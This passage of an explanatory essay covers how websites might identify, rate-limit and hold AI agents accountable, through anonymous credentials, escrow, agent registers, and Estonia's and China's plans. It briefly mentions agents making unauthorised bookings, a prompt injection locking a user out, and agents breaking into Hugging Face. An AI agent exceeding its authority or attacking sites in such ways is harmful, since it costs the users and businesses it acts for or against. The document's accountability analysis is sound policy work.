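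The session tier would be enough to stop a booking agent that kept changing Ana's flight. Enforcing the seat limit requires the unique tier, because a reseller can open many accounts. A persistent identifier used across sites could let them combine their records about Ana, unless it produced a separate pseudonym for each site, as Adler and colleagues require.

The framework's other two parts are reputation and accountability. A site could learn to trust a regular customer whose agent looks like an unknown bot, and be wary of users who keep changing identifiers to avoid a history. When a site reported an abusive user, the deployer would have to act, much as email providers act on spam reports. Cloudflare plans to require evidence of such controls before it grants an agent or deployer verified status. This gives deployers a reason to cooperate, but in the session tier, and often in the account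 tier, the site still depends on the deployer to distinguish honestly between its users.

Some of this is already available to Cloudflare's customers through an early-access feature that gives sites a hashed user ID, so they can block one account behind an agent without blocking the rest. Most of the framework is still a plan. The companies are forming a working group and intend to take specific problems to the IETF, but have announced no timetable. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that the coalition's members are unnamed and that the post deals mainly with agents hosted remotely rather than on the user's own computer.

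Cloudflare argues that the issue is urgent because sites won't be able to block agents once agents make up most of their traffic. It has reported that bots already account for more than half of internet traffic, but that figure includes crawlers, and Rijo notes that the post gives no figure for agents.

### Iris scans and the regulators

Sada said in November 2026 that World had more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of whom had verified themselves in person. Those verified users are about one in 400 people worldwide, so a site that required in-person verification by World would exclude almost everyone. Regulators have also restricted the project in several countries, mainly over how it obtained consent and what data it stored.

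Kenya's regulator found that giving people cryptocurrency for their iris scans broke the rule that they must provide biometric data voluntarily, according to Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*. In January 2026 the regulator confirmed that Tools for Humanity had deleted all the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. Colombia's regulator also concluded that payment could sway people's decisions. Its order to close the operation and delete the data is now final, according to ENTER.CO's *SIC confirma el cierre de World Foundation en Colombia*.

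World argues that the iris codes it stores stop being personal data because it encrypts them and splits them among several systems. The Colombian regulator rejected this because the system could still identify people. World seems unable to avoid this problem entirely, since a system that refuses second credentials has to recognise an iris it has scanned before. El País' *World paraliza de nuevo su actividad de escaneado de iris en España* (2026) also points out that somebody who obtained the stored template could impersonate its owner, and people can't replace their irises.

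The Bavarian authority that supervises World in the EU ruled in December 2024 that World had broken several data protection rules. According to Infobae's *Worldcoin pospone su relanzamiento en España tras recibir una advertencia* (2026), the authority ordered World to delete iris codes it had stored without the necessary security and to let users erase their data. Erasure makes it harder to ensure that each person enrols only once, because World could not recognise someone whose code it had completely deleted.

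Spain had stopped the scans earlier in 2024, after about 400,000 people had taken part. World reopened in Barcelona in February 2026 but closed again within days, when the regulator warned it to justify its need for biometrics. The warning was not a finding that the new version broke the law. World has also launched in Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and other European countries.

The same Spanish regulator has made the biometric defence against credential sharing harder to use. In a case about a digital identity app, it ruled that people can't freely consent to a face check if the service requires one. The trade body replies that an optional check would remove the protection, because anyone wanting to share a credential would choose a PIN instead. Both points seem right, so a site may have to accept some sharing. The identity company Yoti withdrew its app from Spanish app stores in September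 after a €950,000 fine over biometrics, though an appeal could bring it back, according to Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*.

### Coercion and people without credentials

An abusive partner or employer could force somebody to lend a credential, and the delegation would look normal to the site. Expiry dates limit how long this can go on. But the rule of one per person makes the damage worse. If a site suspends the victim's pseudonym for what the abuser's agent did, the victim can't start again with the same credential. An issuer could cancel and replace the credential, but might have to keep more information about its holders to do so safely.

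Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents, whose posts would then look less credible than everyone else's. Having several issuers helps only if at least one is beyond that government's reach.

Adler and colleagues suggest that sites use personhood credentials only for optional extras, so that people without documents can still use basic services. They add that new issuers might help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity for online transactions. But they expect agents without a credential to look suspicious, since anyone trustworthy would have a reason to show one. If they are right, people who can't get a credential will be at a disadvantage even where it is optional. The airline could reduce that harm by asking for a credential only when it gives away something scarce, such as free seat holds, and by accepting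 a refundable deposit from anyone who has none.

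## Can an agent be accountable without exposing its user?

An identifier that lets sites hold an agent accountable for its past behaviour also lets them track its user. Suppose Ana's assistant signs every request with the same key, which no other assistant uses. In one month it compares fares on forty airline sites, looks for a divorce lawyer and books an appointment at a clinic. The sites can recognise the key without knowing Ana's name, and if they sell their logs to the same data broker, the broker can combine them into one history. Once any of the sites learns who she is, for instance when she pays, its logs can link the whole history to her.

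Web Bot Auth mostly avoids exposing users because a deployer usually signs for all its users with one key. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) calls extending the standard to individual users an "unacceptable privacy risk".

A registry can collect a similar history without data brokers. If every site checks with the registry that the assistant's credential is still valid, the registry can record which sites the assistant visited and when. It could instead publish a list of withdrawn credentials for sites to download. But each credential would then need a fixed number to look up in the list, and sites could use that number to link Ana's visits to one another. Sites have less need to check credentials that expire within hours.

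People who run bots may also want anonymity. Eric Rescorla, an independent engineer, and Richard Barnes of Cisco give some reasons in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, a draft they submitted to the IETF. A government site could block a bot that tracks police activity, a housing site could block one that looks for discrimination, and a shop could block one that compares prices.

### Three levels of protection

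Selective disclosure means showing part of a credential and hiding the rest. The booking agent's credential might contain Ana's name, her home city, her $500 budget for the trip and the agent's own $300 limit. The airline needs only the agent's limit. The issuer can hash each statement together with a random value, then sign the list of hashes. The agent reveals the $300 statement and its random value, and the airline checks that they produce one of the signed hashes. The airline can't check guesses about the hidden statements because it doesn't have their random values. Verifiable credentials with ordinary signatures already support selective disclosure, according to W3C meeting minutes from October 2025. But a hotel that checks the same credential sees the same signature as the airline, so the two can still match Ana's visits.

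A different pseudonym for each site prevents this. The agent's software computes it from a secret and the site's name:

pseudonym = F(secret, site)

F can be a function like the HMAC in a macaroon. As with a personhood credential, the airline can recognise and block Ana's pseudonym but can't link it to her pseudonym at the hotel. The agent also has to prove that the secret belongs to a valid credential, or it could invent a new pseudonym at any time. The airline can still build a history of everything the pseudonym does on its site.

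With unlinkable presentations, even two visits to the same site look unrelated. Privacy Pass, a protocol that Mozilla dates to 2018, does this with blind signatures. Ana's software picks a random number and disguises it, and the issuer signs the disguised version. The software then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original number. The issuer has never seen that number, so it can't recognise the resulting token when a site receives it. Sites accept each token only once. If the issuer gives each customer 100 tokens an hour, nobody can make more than 100 requests an hour. Neither the issuer nor the site can tell from the tokens who made the requests.

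### What newer cryptography adds and costs

A blind-signature token shows only that it is valid. BBS, a newer signature scheme, combines unlinkability with selective disclosure. The issuer signs several statements at once. For each site, the holder produces a fresh proof that it has a valid signature on all of them, and reveals only the statements it chooses. The site never sees the signature, so it can't match visits by comparing signatures. W3C participants were still working on pseudonyms for BBS in October 2025.

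A general zero-knowledge proof can do the same for a credential with an ordinary signature, such as a digital driving licence. It can also prove facts that the issuer didn't write in the credential. For example, Ana's booking agent could prove that its $300 limit covers a $280 fare without revealing the limit. An airline that knew the limit would also know how much it could charge her.

General proofs require far more computation and data than credentials designed for one purpose, as Rescorla and Barnes note in their IETF draft. Cloudflare measured four of the cheaper kinds. Its figures imply these totals for issuing and checking enough credentials for 1,000 requests:

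| Scheme | What the client gets | Server time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA | 1,000 single-use tokens | 2.7 seconds | 812 KB |
| VOPRF | 1,000 single-use tokens | 0.16 seconds | 160 KB |
| Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) | One credential for up to 1,000 requests | 0.74 seconds | 289 KB |
| Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) | One credential with a balance that the server can change | 1.8 seconds | 2 MB |

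Even ACT needs less than two milliseconds of server time and about two kilobytes per request, which most sites could handle. A bigger limitation is that only someone with the issuer's secret key can check an ARC or ACT credential. That suits a site that issues its own credentials, but forty unrelated airlines couldn't safely share a key. Cloudflare suggests that BBS could get around this.

Credentials need quantum-safe privacy sooner than they need quantum-safe protection against forgery. Somebody could record traffic now and identify the users later with a quantum computer. Forging credentials with one isn't possible until a powerful enough machine exists, so issuers have time to change schemes. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) therefore requires privacy to survive quantum computers but doesn't yet require the same of forgery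 protection. Rescorla and Barnes rejected BBS+, a close relative of BBS, partly because they saw no obvious way to make it quantum-safe. A general proof should be easier to adapt, since it can in principle work with whatever signatures replace today's.

### Anonymous Bot Authentication

Rescorla and Barnes combine both kinds of cryptography, so that a client (the program that visits a site) needs the expensive proof only occasionally. Their April 2026 version, also an IETF draft, works as follows:

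1. The client registers with an endorser, which applies its own published policy. It might check that the deployer is a registered company, or charge $100. The endorser then gives the client a signed credential.
2. When the client first visits a site, it proves in zero knowledge that it has a valid credential from this endorser. The site learns who the endorser is, but not which client is visiting.
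3. The proof includes a value called a nullifier, which depends on the client's credential, the site's domain name and the current period, such as a day. If the client tries to enrol twice in one period, the site sees the same nullifier again and refuses. Other sites see different nullifiers, so they can't use them to match the client.
4. The site issues an ARC credential for a fixed number of requests. The client makes a cheap proof from it for each request. The site can't link these requests to each other unless the client exceeds its limit.

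The site has to give every client of an endorser the same limit, because a client with an unusual limit would be recognisable. Suppose an endorser has 10,000 clients and the airline allows each of them 100 requests a day. Together they can send:

10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 requests a day

If the airline can handle only 200,000, it has to reduce everyone's limit to 20 or stop accepting the endorser. It can't single out the worst client. If one client spends its 100 requests guessing customers' passwords, the airline may notice the guesses, but the credentials don't show whether one client made them all or 100 clients made one each. The endorser can't trace the requests either, and the same client can get another 100 the next day. The airline could still block an IP address if the client keeps using the same one.

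Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a bot can also get several credentials if registration is cheap, and that clients interested in different sites can pool their allowances. They warn that the design has had little security analysis. The Web Bot Auth working group set aside 40 minutes for the design in its July agenda (IETF, 2026), but it is still an individual draft.

### PACT and credentials with a hidden balance

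A related project, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), would let sites respond to a client's behaviour without identifying it. Cloudflare announced the project with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify in June 2026 (TechSpot, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic*, 2026). It mainly aims to spare people from CAPTCHAs, but according to Schlesinger (2026), participants at a workshop in May also counted AI agents in browsers as software acting for a user.

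Mozilla argues that bots do harm mainly by operating on a scale that people can't, so a site needs to limit each visitor's requests but doesn't need to know who the visitor is. The limit has to be tied to something scarce, or an attacker will keep creating new identities. Apple and Google tied it to approved devices, but Mozilla proposes using things many people already have, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an established account.

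Engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare turned PACT into a proposed design called MoLE (Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements). Suppose Ana pays for a VPN, a service that hides her network address and often causes sites to treat her as a bot. The VPN company can act as an Anchor, which vouches for its customers by giving them Endorsements. The airline uses a Moderator, which controls access to its site and decides which Anchors to trust. Ana's assistant gives the Moderator an Endorsement and proves that it came from one of those Anchors, without revealing which one. The Moderator then gives the assistant a Credential with a balance that the Moderator can test and change but can't see.

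With invented numbers, the balance might change like this:

| Event | Balance afterwards | What the Moderator learns about the balance |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gets a Credential | 20 | Everyone starts with 20 |
| It searches for a fare, which costs 1 | 19 | It was at least 1 |
| It buys a ticket, which earns 30 | 49 | Nothing new |
| It holds many seats at once, which costs 40 | 9 | It was at least 40 |
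| It tries to do so again | 9 | It is below 40 |

The Moderator can't connect the rows, so it doesn't know that the visitor who bought the ticket later held the seats. To prove that a balance b covers a charge c, the assistant proves that it can write b − c in binary with a fixed number of digits. When the balance is 49 and the charge is 40, the difference is 9:

9 = 8×1 + 4×0 + 2×0 + 1×1

The Moderator receives the digits in disguised form, with a proof that each is 0 or 1 and that they add up correctly. When the balance is 9, the difference is −31, and no set of such digits can add up to it. After a successful test, the old Credential stops working and the Moderator returns a new one with the updated balance. The Moderator can cut off a visitor by not returning a new Credential.

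An agent could use its user's Credentials. If Ana's assistant misbehaved, she would then lose access, but the site still wouldn't learn her name. If the Moderator served many sites, one prompt injection could lock her out of all of them. Alternatively, the deployer could act as an Anchor and vouch for its own agents.

On a first visit, a Moderator can't give a bank's customers a larger starting balance than people who only solved a CAPTCHA, because the difference would reveal the hidden Anchor. Mozilla therefore expects Moderators to set the starting balance to suit the weakest Anchor they accept. Schlesinger and colleagues estimate an attacker's total access as X × E, where X is the number of requests the attacker can make before losing a Credential and E is the number of Endorsements they hold. If X is 20, an attacker with five Endorsements can make 100 requests, and one who buys 5,000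 from other people can make 100,000.

*PACT the open web doesnt need another trust oligopoly* (2026), a blog post that predates the MoLE drafts, raises this market as a central objection. It predicts that people will farm and sell tokens, and that sites will respond by requiring approved hardware after all. MoLE's adjustable balances make a bought Credential less valuable but don't prevent the trade. The post also argues that security staff will lose evidence they now rely on, because they will see a valid token instead of a visitor's pattern of behaviour.

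Much of MoLE is unfinished. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) leaves open how ACT's operations will carry out the balance tests, and its sections on privacy and security are mostly lists of topics to cover. Rescorla and Barnes, who rebuilt their own system on MoLE in July, noticed that one of MoLE's nullifiers doesn't seem to include the Moderator's identity. They worry that this could stop a client from using one Endorsement with several Moderators. It could also let Moderators recognise the same client by comparing nullifiers.

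Even with a finished version, sites could recognise the assistant by its IP address or the timing of its requests, and the airline would need Ana's name to change her flight. Anonymous credentials would protect her mainly while the assistant compares fares.

### What anonymity rules out

| | One key everywhere | A pseudonym for each site | Unlinkable, with a fixed limit | Unlinkable, with a hidden balance |
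|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sites combine their records of a client? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can one site follow a client over time? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can a site cut off one client? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but only while handling one of its requests |
| Can an auditor list what one client did? | Yes | On one site | No | No |

Rescorla and Barnes concede in their IETF draft that their system can't support lists of named bots to admit or block, or audits of a particular bot, and they say this is intentional. According to the IETF (2025) minutes, Rescorla defended anonymous browsing at a working group meeting in November 2025 and wanted the group to concentrate on protecting sites from heavy traffic. Martin Thomson, another participant, saw the problem as one of reputation, which would let sites offer some bots better service.

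Rescorla's approach suits a bot that reads public pages, where the main burden on the site is traffic. It doesn't help with an agent that makes one unauthorised €400 booking, because a single booking is well within any reasonable rate limit. Operators who want better service can also identify their bots voluntarily, so a site could accept both named and anonymous bots.

Endorsers can restore some control by vetting their clients more strictly. One endorser might accept only non-profit archives, and a site could then admit all of that endorser's clients. But the more specific the policy, the fewer clients meet it, and if an endorser has only one client, its endorsement identifies that client.

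### Identity held in escrow

Escrow is meant to provide both privacy and attribution. Sites wouldn't know who sent a request, but a third party could find out if a court ordered it to. Neither Anonymous Bot Authentication nor MoLE allows this. A court could make an endorser name its 10,000 clients, but the endorser's records wouldn't show which of them sent a particular request, even if the site cooperated. Schlesinger and colleagues explicitly designed MoLE to withstand cooperation between endorsers and sites.

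An escrow system would therefore have to add identifying information to each request, such as the agent's registration number encrypted with the escrow holder's public key. The agent could prove in zero knowledge that the encrypted number matches its credential. The airline would store the encrypted number without being able to read it. If the agent caused serious harm, the airline could ask a court to order the escrow holder to decrypt the number for that request only. To guard against a dishonest escrow holder, five organisations could each hold part of the decryption key, with any three needed to decrypt.

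The main argument for escrow is that victims would have somebody to sue. A rate limit doesn't compensate anyone, and a hidden balance only reduces the wrongdoer's future access. Most users would never have their identities revealed, and the possibility of being identified might make deployers more careful.

The main argument against escrow is that the key can open every stored record. A thief or government with the key could identify the sender of any request whose record it also had, including requests made years earlier. People who monitor the police would have to trust courts in the same country with their identities. When the agent, the site and the escrow holder are in different countries, somebody also has to decide which country's court orders count.

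Escrow is also least useful against determined criminals, who can register through a shell company or use somebody else's credential. And it wouldn't restore most of what anonymity prevents. A court order could take weeks, which is too slow to stop a malfunctioning agent. An auditor who wanted an agent's full history would have to open everyone's records to find the right ones.

A company that runs agents has a simpler option. It can sign requests in its own name, attach a new random reference number to each one, and keep a private record of which customer each number belongs to. The airline could quote the number to have an agent stopped immediately, and could ask a court for the customer's name. The company usually knows what its agents do, so no new party learns about Ana. There is also no single key that can identify every company's customers. But the airline has to rely on the company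 to keep accurate records, and a government could demand those records in bulk.

This would probably be enough for the dispute over Ana's €400, since the airline could reach the company and the company could find her instructions. It doesn't work for people who run their own agents, because naming the deployer then names them. They would have to choose between identifying themselves and using an anonymous credential, which may not be enough for a purchase.

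## Should agents be registered, as vehicles and companies are?

The company behind Ana's assistant can tell the airline which customer sent the booking agent, but only if the airline can find the company. A register of agents would give the airline a place to look up the company. States already keep registers of cars, aircraft and companies for similar reasons, and some work much better than others.

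### What older registers achieved

| Register | What an entry covers | Who can look it up | Why people register | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number plates (Britain) | A vehicle and its keeper | Police, and others with a good reason | Driving without a plate is an offence that police and cameras can spot | Copied or obscured plates |
| Aircraft tail numbers (US) | An aircraft and its owner | Anyone, though private owners can ask to hide their details | An unregistered aircraft can't legally fly | Trusts and shell companies that hide the real owner |
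| Drones (US) | One person's whole collection for hobbyists, each drone for businesses | The aviation regulator and police | Fines | Flying unregistered, or faking the drone's identifying signal |
| Companies (Britain) | A company, its directors and the people who control it | Anyone | Owners can't get limited liability otherwise | False names and stand-in directors |
| Legal Entity Identifiers | An organisation and its parent | Anyone | Financial firms have to refuse many trades without one | Trading where no rule requires a code |
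| Domain owners | A domain and its registrant | Anyone until 2018, and now mostly people whose requests the registrar accepts | Registrars require contact details | False details and proxy services |

A number plate identifies the vehicle's keeper, who may not have been driving. British law therefore requires the keeper to name the driver or face a fine of up to £1,000 and six penalty points. A similar rule could require the assistant's company to name the customer behind a disputed booking. But plates are easy to copy, and when someone copies one, the fines go to the keeper of the genuine plate.

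Registers also go out of date. In 2010 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that it had unreliable records for about a third of the 357,000 registered aircraft, partly because owners had sold their aircraft or changed address without reporting it. The FAA responded by making registrations expire after three years, a period it later extended to seven.

The FAA has required most drone owners to register since December 2015. Most registered drones must now also broadcast Remote ID, a radio signal that gives the drone's identifier and position, and usually the pilot's position. Anyone nearby can receive the signal, but only the FAA and police can match it to an owner. The FAA had about 790,000 drone registrations in October 2024, so the rule reached many owners, but that count doesn't show how many others ignored it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal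 agencies, found in June 2024 that the police agencies it interviewed knew little about Remote ID, and that the FAA had no firm timetable for a system that would let officers look up a drone's owner themselves. Anyone with a cheap radio can also fake the signal, because the FAA doesn't require drones to digitally sign it.

Britain long required companies to register without verifying the information they filed. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found more than 4,000 children under two listed as controlling a company, including one who had not yet been born. A businessman, Kevin Brewer, had registered a company in the name of the responsible minister to show how easy it was, and he became the first person convicted of filing false information with the registrar. Identity checks for new directors and owners became compulsory only in November 2025.

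Legal Entity Identifiers spread because banks and brokers had to turn away clients without one. From January 2018, European rules barred investment firms from making many trades for such clients, and the number of identifiers worldwide roughly doubled during 2017. Holders are supposed to renew their identifiers every year, but many let them lapse.

The directory of domain owners was never very accurate. A 2010 study for ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, found that only 23% of its records were fully accurate. When European privacy law took effect in 2018, registrars hid most owners' details. The consultancy Interisle estimated in 2021 that the public directory did not identify 86.5% of owners, up from 24% before the law took effect. The registrars still have the details, so the directory now works rather like an escrow system in which each registrar decides whose requests to answer.

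A register seems to work when somebody refuses to deal with anything that isn't on it. Refusal is easier at physical places like roads and airports, but the identifiers for financial trades show that it can work without a physical barrier. Each entry also has to lead to somebody whom a penalty would hurt, and somebody has to check new entries and remove old ones. The ERC-8004 registries for agents don't check entries or shut out agents that aren't registered, and most of their entries don't lead to a working agent.

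### A licence plate with a hidden owner

The workshop that Hadfield and Hendrycks hosted in August 2026 produced a design for registering agents. For Ana's booking agent, the process described by Hadfield and colleagues would be roughly:

1. The agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to a legally responsible person or organisation.
2. The registry gives it a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID), which doesn't reveal who that is.
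3. The registry also stores an agent profile. This lists the agent's principal, its permissions and who granted them, its provider, the models it uses and the tests they have undergone.
4. The airline decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm only that the PPID exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile.
5. A neutral third party keeps the sensitive information in escrow, and releases it through a legal process if the agent causes harm.

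Hadfield and colleagues compare the PPID to a licence plate. Unlike a plate, which is the same for everyone who sees it, a "pairwise" identifier is normally different for each site, like the per-site pseudonyms in other schemes. A hotel and an airline therefore couldn't warn each other about Ana's agent by quoting its number, and would have to go through the registry.

The design is easy to start because it needs no new law and lets sites choose to check nothing, but few deployers will bother to register if nobody turns them away. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter requirements for consequential actions, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or making biological materials. Barriers are most likely to work there. They also note that an agent could avoid banks by using cryptocurrencies, which have no identity layer and no central office to reverse a payment. They suggest that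 developers train agents not to use cryptocurrency without explicit human instruction, but this would do little about a developer who wants the agent to misbehave.

In 2023, before agents were common, Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models so that governments would at least know which models existed. Hadfield's later work extends the argument to agents by comparing them to companies, which must be identifiable before anyone can sue them. Registration could also be a step towards limited legal personhood for agents, though Hadfield and colleagues doubt that accountability requires personhood and warn that owners could use it to shift blame onto their agents.

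Investigators traced the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to OpenAI without a register. Hadfield and colleagues worry more about a future attacker who hides, but such an attacker wouldn't register honestly. A register would help mainly by making unregistered agents stand out, which it can do only after most legitimate agents are registered.

An alternative design requires no responsible person, and agents can register with or without a human operator. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an individual internet draft that expired in November, copies the structure of the domain name system, with a governing authority, registry operators and competing registrars. It ties an agent's identity to a security chip or smart card where one is available, so anyone who wants 1,000 highly trusted identities has to get 1,000 devices. Agents without such hardware can join at a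 lower level of trust.

This makes fake identities more expensive, but unlike a number plate, it doesn't help a victim trace the owner. If the booking agent had such an identity and no registered owner, the airline could refuse to deal with it again, but the chip wouldn't identify anyone from whom it could recover €400.

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia, which already gives residents digital identities, has gone further than most countries towards an official register. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) announced the plan in June. Under the plan, an agent would act for a person, company or organisation within limits that others could check. For example, it might be allowed only to view data, or to prepare payments up to a certain amount.

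The bill is much narrower. According to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*, only private individuals will be able to register agents at first, and only one each. Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, says that agents won't get identities of their own. She describes the code as an additional code for the person, which distinguishes them from the machine acting for them. A central database would show which agent acts for whom. Registration would be voluntary, and services wouldn't have to accept the code.

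The bill responds to a real problem. ERR News describes an Estonian e-resident who lets Claude deal with the tax office and manage bank accounts, and only occasionally enters a security code himself. The tax office can't easily tell which actions are his. But a registration code that covers one agent per person wouldn't distinguish an assistant from the other agents it starts, or limit what any of them does.

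Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, sent the government 11 pages of objections and called the bill dangerous in its current form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argues that registration achieves nothing unless the agent also gets a way to authenticate and sign that is as strong as the national ID card. If people gave all their permissions to something weaker, the whole system would be less secure. The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications supports the general direction but wants the law to make clear that the person stays responsible. The data protection regulator has questioned what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*.

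Vahtras replies that changing the law first will keep it from delaying the technology later, and that the state can abandon the idea with little loss if it proves unworkable. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* that the cabinet approved the bill on 12 November as an amendment to the Public Information Act.

In *AI agents need collars, not passports*, Mõtsküla objects to the idea of an agent having an identity, and argues that the important information is what the agent may do and who answers for it. Scoped tokens and the planned European digital identity wallet can already carry that information. Mõtsküla compares the right kind of tag to a dog's collar, which names the owner without giving the dog any status. The minister's description of the code is closer to this than the June announcement was, but the tag would still need to come with a list of what the agent is permitted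 to do.

A separate project, the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, is responsible for most of that work. It has €1 million and runs until April 2028. It will study how a public service can check an agent's authority, and treats reading information, taking an action and obtaining a signature as separate permissions. If Estonia's tax office eventually accepts only agents with a code and a checked permission, unregistered agents will be shut out of its services, which the bill itself doesn't do.

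### China's identity codes

China's plan looks more like vehicle registration. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”* (2026) explains seven standards that the ministry produced with more than 70 companies. A registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, and issues it credentials and a unique identity code. The provider can suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

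Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, citing the South China Morning Post, described a Chinese plan for a unified identity framework covering all AI agents. The standards are only guidance for now. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from a project that monitors Chinese standards for European organisations, reports that officials intend to make the identity codes mandatory after pilot tests. Foreign agents might then need a Chinese code to operate in China.

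The wider policy is also tentative about a national register. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that guidelines issued by Chinese authorities in May mention exploring a registration platform. If the codes become compulsory, China will be able to exclude unregistered agents, a power that Estonia's bill does not provide. It will also be able to switch agents off centrally, either because they are malfunctioning or because they are unwelcome.

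### What a know-your-agent check covers

Companies aren't waiting for governments. Several sell know-your-agent checks, which Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026) compares to the know-your-customer checks that banks perform. Shufti, an identity verification company, sells a fairly typical version. Help Net Security's *Shufti ties AI agent actions to verified owners and permissions* describes what it covers:

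| Subject | What Shufti's product checks |
|---|---|
| The agent | Whether it is a known agent, or how it behaves if it isn't, with a trust score either way |
| The owner | The identity of the person or business behind it |
| The permissions | Whether the request falls within a mandate with stated actions, limits and an expiry date |
| Risky or out-of-mandate requests | Whether the authorising person passes a selfie check |

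A bank might let agents see balances and pay approved bills, but ask for a further check before they pay anyone new. Ana's €400 charge would fall outside a €50 mandate, so she would get a request to confirm it with a selfie.

The business that receives the agent's request buys this service. In other arrangements, different parties do the work. x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof, lets a website ask an agent for proof of who authorised it. Any issuer the website trusts can supply that proof. Billions, another company, gives agents decentralized identifiers and lets others publish statements about those agents on a blockchain.

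Who pays for an identity check probably affects how well it is done. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested know-your-customer rules by posing as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies. They sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries whose business is registering companies for clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all, although international standards called for them. A firm has little reason to turn away an applicant who pays its fee. An airline that pays for its own checks has more reason to want them done properly, because it bears the loss if they aren't.

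Regulators haven't accepted know-your-agent checks as a replacement for existing ones. A bank must still identify Ana, its customer, however well it recognises her agent. Shufti presents its product as an extension of the usual checks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that US banking agencies left agents out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk, so banks have to rely on their broader risk practices. Singapore's financial regulator has gone further. With industry partners, it has published a reference model in which software checks an agent's identity and authority before each action. Neither the US guidance nor the Singapore model endorses a particular vendor's check.

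There is much less evidence that these products reduce fraud than the marketing suggests. Shufti's announcement gives no figures for fraud before and after a business adopts the product. The company cites a certification for its selfie check, but that check is only one part of the service, and the certification measures its resistance to tricks such as masks. A useful trial would randomly assign similar businesses or transactions to different checks, then compare losses, including fraud that moved to channels without checks. It would also count the honest agents turned away. Until somebody publishes such a trial, the best argument for the checks is that software can enforce a spending limit by blocking purchases above it.

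### A registered agent can still be unreliable

A car needs a number plate and, in most countries, a separate inspection of its brakes. Aircraft have one certificate for registration and another for airworthiness. For agents, only the equivalent of registration is well developed. A know-your-agent check can establish that Ana authorised the booking agent to change her flight, but not whether the agent tends to confuse Saturday with Sunday.

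Hsu, a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and his co-authors propose a separate document for reliability. Their unit is the deployment: a particular version of a model together with its tools, permissions, operating environment and accountable owner. The same product is a different risk when it can only read test data than when it can move real money. They write the scope of the claim as:

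S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

For Ana's booking agent, D is the deployment, and the other terms might be:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | How much the agent does alone | It carries out several steps, but Ana approves each change |
| O | Where it works | Existing tickets with this airline |
| A⁺ | What it may do | Search for flights and submit an approved change |
| A⁻ | What it may not do | Buy new tickets or share passport details |
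| C | What contains it | Approval on Ana's phone, a card limit of €50 and a full log |

The claim is that the agent works reliably inside these limits, and each part of the claim suggests a way to test it. If Ana approves every request within a second, for instance, she probably isn't reviewing them. The claim also expires, though the agent's identity could stay the same. In the examples from Hsu and colleagues, the claim lasts a month or until a material change, such as a new model, whichever comes first.

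The deployer can make the claim itself, test it in its own systems, or have an independent assessor test it. Only an independent test would give the airline much assurance about a company it has never dealt with, and nobody has yet settled who would qualify as an assessor. The proposal is a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether its measures predict real incidents.

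### What should go on the register?

Under American drone rules, a hobbyist pays $5 for one registration number that covers every drone they own, while a business pays $5 for each drone. Estonia's plan for agents is closer to the hobbyist rule, and China's is closer to the business rule. If every agent chat needed its own entry, a company that opened a million chats a day would create more entries within a week than the whole British company register holds.

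Even a register of deployments could become crowded. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents on one internal platform. They suggest assessing the limits that the platform applies to everything on it, and letting each agent inherit the resulting assurances. One breach of those limits would then invalidate the assurances for every agent on the platform, which is appropriate because they all share the same weakness.

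The older registers are a reason to register the deployer and its lasting services, and to leave instances to the deployer's own records. Company registers, for example, list directors but not every employee. Ana's airline would look up the assistant's company, which would then have to find the instance. The law would need a duty like the vehicle keeper's duty to name the driver, because otherwise the company could refuse to say which customer sent the agent.

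Entries for agents would also go stale faster than entries for aircraft. *Agent Identity Managenment* (Zheng, 2025), another individual draft, would give each agent a validity period, after which a gateway could remove the agent automatically. Drake, however, would never revoke an identity, only the devices and names attached to it, so that a bad reputation lasts. The two ideas are compatible if an expired entry stops working but stays on the register, as a revoked identifier does in Hood's scheme.

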